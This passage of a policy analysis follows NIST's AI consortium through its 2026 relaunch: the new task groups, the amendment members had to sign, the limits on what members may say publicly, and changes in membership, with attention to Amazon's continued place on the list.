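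CAISI also still counted the consortium among its partners. In the slides, NIST listed "290+ organizations via the AI Consortium CRADA" among partnerships that could give CAISI private benchmarks and proprietary data. The same list includes CAISI's separate agreements with bodies such as METR and RAND, so the entry doesn't show that Amazon, or any other particular consortium member, had supplied anything.

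### The AI Action Plan and Amazon's response

The AI Action Plan contains more than 90 recommended policies, over 25 of which name NIST. One of them is to convene "the NIST AI Consortium", a name the White House used ten months before NIST officially adopted it. The consortium was to help create a new measurement science "to promote the development of AI". NIST had used much the same language about measurement in 2023, but the goal then was safe and trustworthy AI.

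Amazon welcomed the plan in a short statement, mostly about infrastructure. It wrote that it had invested more than $156 billion in data centres since 2011 and planned to spend another $20 billion in Pennsylvania. It also supported "consistent standards" for secure and responsible AI at state and federal level. The statement did not mention NIST, CAISI or the consortium.

This omission suggests that the consortium was not one of the parts of the plan Amazon most wanted to discuss, but not that Amazon had lost interest in it. A company responding to dozens of recommendations will naturally concentrate on those it values most, and Amazon still listed the consortium in its G7 report that October.

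### The relaunch of May 2026

NIST announced the consortium's new name on 29 May 2026 and said it would concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption". The consortium would continue some of its old work and add work that does not measure safety, including investing in science that uses AI and promoting American AI technology.

NIST replaced the five working groups with six task groups. It did not publish a comparison, so the matches below are approximate and are based on the groups' subjects.

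| Original working group | Closest task groups of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI risk management | Annotation for AI Risks and Validity; AI Documentation Cards |
| Synthetic content | None |
| Capability evaluations | AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods; Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft |
| Red-teaming | Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), in part |
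| Safety and security | Chemical and Biological Security, in part |

Evaluation is the part of the consortium's earlier work that most clearly continues. The methods group will look for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI. The TEVV group will work with outside contributors on a "zero draft", a preliminary but thorough version of a standard, for the private organisations that set technical standards. These organisations often take years to agree on one, and a good draft could save them time. A company of Amazon's size may be able to influence the text twice, first through the consortium and then at the standards body.

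The documentation group is to produce templates for describing datasets, models and tests. A completed template might record where the training data came from, what the model is for and how it performed in testing. This continues the approach of the risk-reporting template that members presented in December 2024, though NIST has not said whether the new group will build on that template.

Annotation means having people label records according to a set scheme. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 chatbot conversations and mark the harmful ones. If they disagree about 30 of them, the definition of harm is probably too vague to support a reliable score. The annotation group's tools will go to an existing NIST programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI.

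BENGAL is a new consortium group that NIST will run with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. It will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The word "bias" is back in a group's title a year after the dispute over "AI fairness", but this group is meant to benefit analysts rather than, say, loan applicants. It is also meant to find ways of dealing with misinformation, although the AI Action Plan told NIST to delete references to misinformation from the AI RMF.

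The original consortium dealt with discrimination less well than critics of the Trump administration's changes may suggest. A participant in the November 2023 workshop, writing for Tech Policy Press, recalled asking NIST to address civil society's concerns in every working group, because bias affects evaluation, red-teaming and synthetic content. NIST did not do so, and it reworked the proposed group on society and technology, which was not among the final five working groups.

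The consortium no longer has a group for synthetic content, which fits Wired's report about the March 2025 amendment, but it may still cover the subject. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the official notice, lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among the consortium's focus areas, along with healthcare, energy and agriculture. Outside the consortium, NIST was building a benchmark for tools that detect deepfakes in forensic evidence.

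NIST described the chemical and biological group as a restart of one from the consortium's "previous incarnation". The earlier group was not among the original five, so NIST must have created it later, and it must have stopped work before May 2026. Members of the new group will share ways to measure and evaluate AI that are relevant to chemical and biological security. Its work is the closest match to Amazon's stated interest in domain-specific risks, while the methods group is closest to Amazon's stated interest in evaluating very large models. There is no public evidence that Amazon has joined either group.

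Several of the task groups contribute to projects that NIST or IARPA already runs. Outsiders will find these groups easier to judge than the nine broad tasks of 2023, because they can check whether a zero draft or a documentation template has been published. But the arrangement gives members less say in what the consortium works on. According to PolicyRisk, NIST will also have sole discretion over who joins any separate groups on national security research.

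The vocabulary changed again in the autumn, when Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and giving his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI" in early December. NIST's call for members now refers to "Super Intelligence Metrology", under a heading that still includes "NIST AI Consortium". Developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outperforms humans at almost everything, but NIST appears to have only swapped the terms, and the consortium's subject is the same.

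### What existing members had to sign

Existing members kept their places without reapplying. NIST wrote in its press release that they "must sign" an amendment, but in the official notice, published the same day, it wrote that they "may be asked to" (NIST, 2026). By late July, NIST had sent a draft amendment to every original member whose agreement was still active.

Each organisation had to check that the draft gave its correct name and principal investigator, and someone with the legal authority to bind the organisation had to sign it. If the investigator had changed, the member had to get a corrected draft before signing. Other changes to the project team would go into a separate amendment later, and new people could not take part until NIST had returned a completed copy with their names in it. The people at Amazon who signed up in 2024 may well have left or changed roles by 2026, and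 this rule could delay their replacements.

NIST can end the agreement of a member that rejects new terms, so Amazon may have had to decide in 2025 and again in 2026 whether to accept a change in the consortium's direction. Neither decision appears to be public.

It is also unclear whether the consortium kept its $1,000 annual fee. PolicyRisk's automated summary describes the consortium as having "no cost to join", but this is weak evidence, and the phrase could mean only that applying is free.

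### What members may now say

NIST has given members approved wording since the beginning. Much of it is the same in the 2023 and 2026 versions, including the reference to "new measurement science" and the warning that NIST does not endorse products. The stated purpose of the members' work changed from promoting trustworthy AI and its responsible use to promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI".

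The larger change is that members now need NIST's clearance to say anything about the consortium beyond the approved text. "Any further public statements should not be made," NIST wrote in its July answers to members' questions. When one member asked whether it could write on LinkedIn that it was excited to belong, NIST replied with the approved text, which includes no such statement. In February 2024, Amazon added two research interests and a $5 million pledge to the standard wording. It would now need NIST's clearance for a similar announcement.

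NIST has some reason to require a fixed text, which prevents members from leaving out the disclaimer that NIST endorses no product. AWS, for example, left it out when it mentioned the collaboration in sales material. But NIST could have stopped misleading advertising by requiring the disclaimer and banning claims of endorsement. Its rule also prevents members from saying, without permission, which task group they belong to or how many people they have assigned.

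This makes a member's work very hard to check from outside. NIST is now the main source of information about what any member does, and it has said that members will receive the complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes. Outsiders have to rely on what NIST chooses to publish and on freedom of information requests, for instance for Amazon's signed amendment.

### Who is still on the list

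NIST expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that little was happening before then. It is not clear from the public record how much the task groups have done since.

The member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 190 entries, including "Amazon.com, Inc." The first list, published in February 2024, has 225, one of which is a duplicate entry for the non-profit Humane Intelligence. NIST counted more than 290 members in December 2024 and more than 280 in May 2026. If those 280 were all active, the consortium has lost about a third of its members since the relaunch. The loss could be smaller if NIST was counting every organisation that had ever joined.

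About 135 of the original 224 entries are still on the membership list, about 90 are gone, and roughly 55 are new. These figures come from comparing names and are approximate, because some organisations have changed how they appear and a few universities appear more than once. Kaiser and KPMG had separate entries in 2024 but now share one, "Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (KPMG LLP)", presumably by mistake.

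Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all stayed. Accenture, Bank of America, Databricks, Hugging Face, Princeton and Stanford are among those no longer listed. Newer members include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI, which is listed as SpaceXAI.

The departures don't follow a simple political pattern. The civil rights group UnidosUS and the Electronic Privacy Information Center have left, but Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance remain, and Black in AI has joined since the first list. Most of the specialist AI safety organisations are still members, including the Center for AI Safety, METR and Redwood Research.

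NIST does not explain why names are missing. Some organisations may have refused the amendment, and others may have merged, closed or failed to reply. If NIST removed every member that did not sign, Amazon's entry means that it accepted the new terms. But NIST has not said that it removed them. The date on the list is weak evidence that it did, because NIST updated its call for members on the same day and may have been revising several pages at once.
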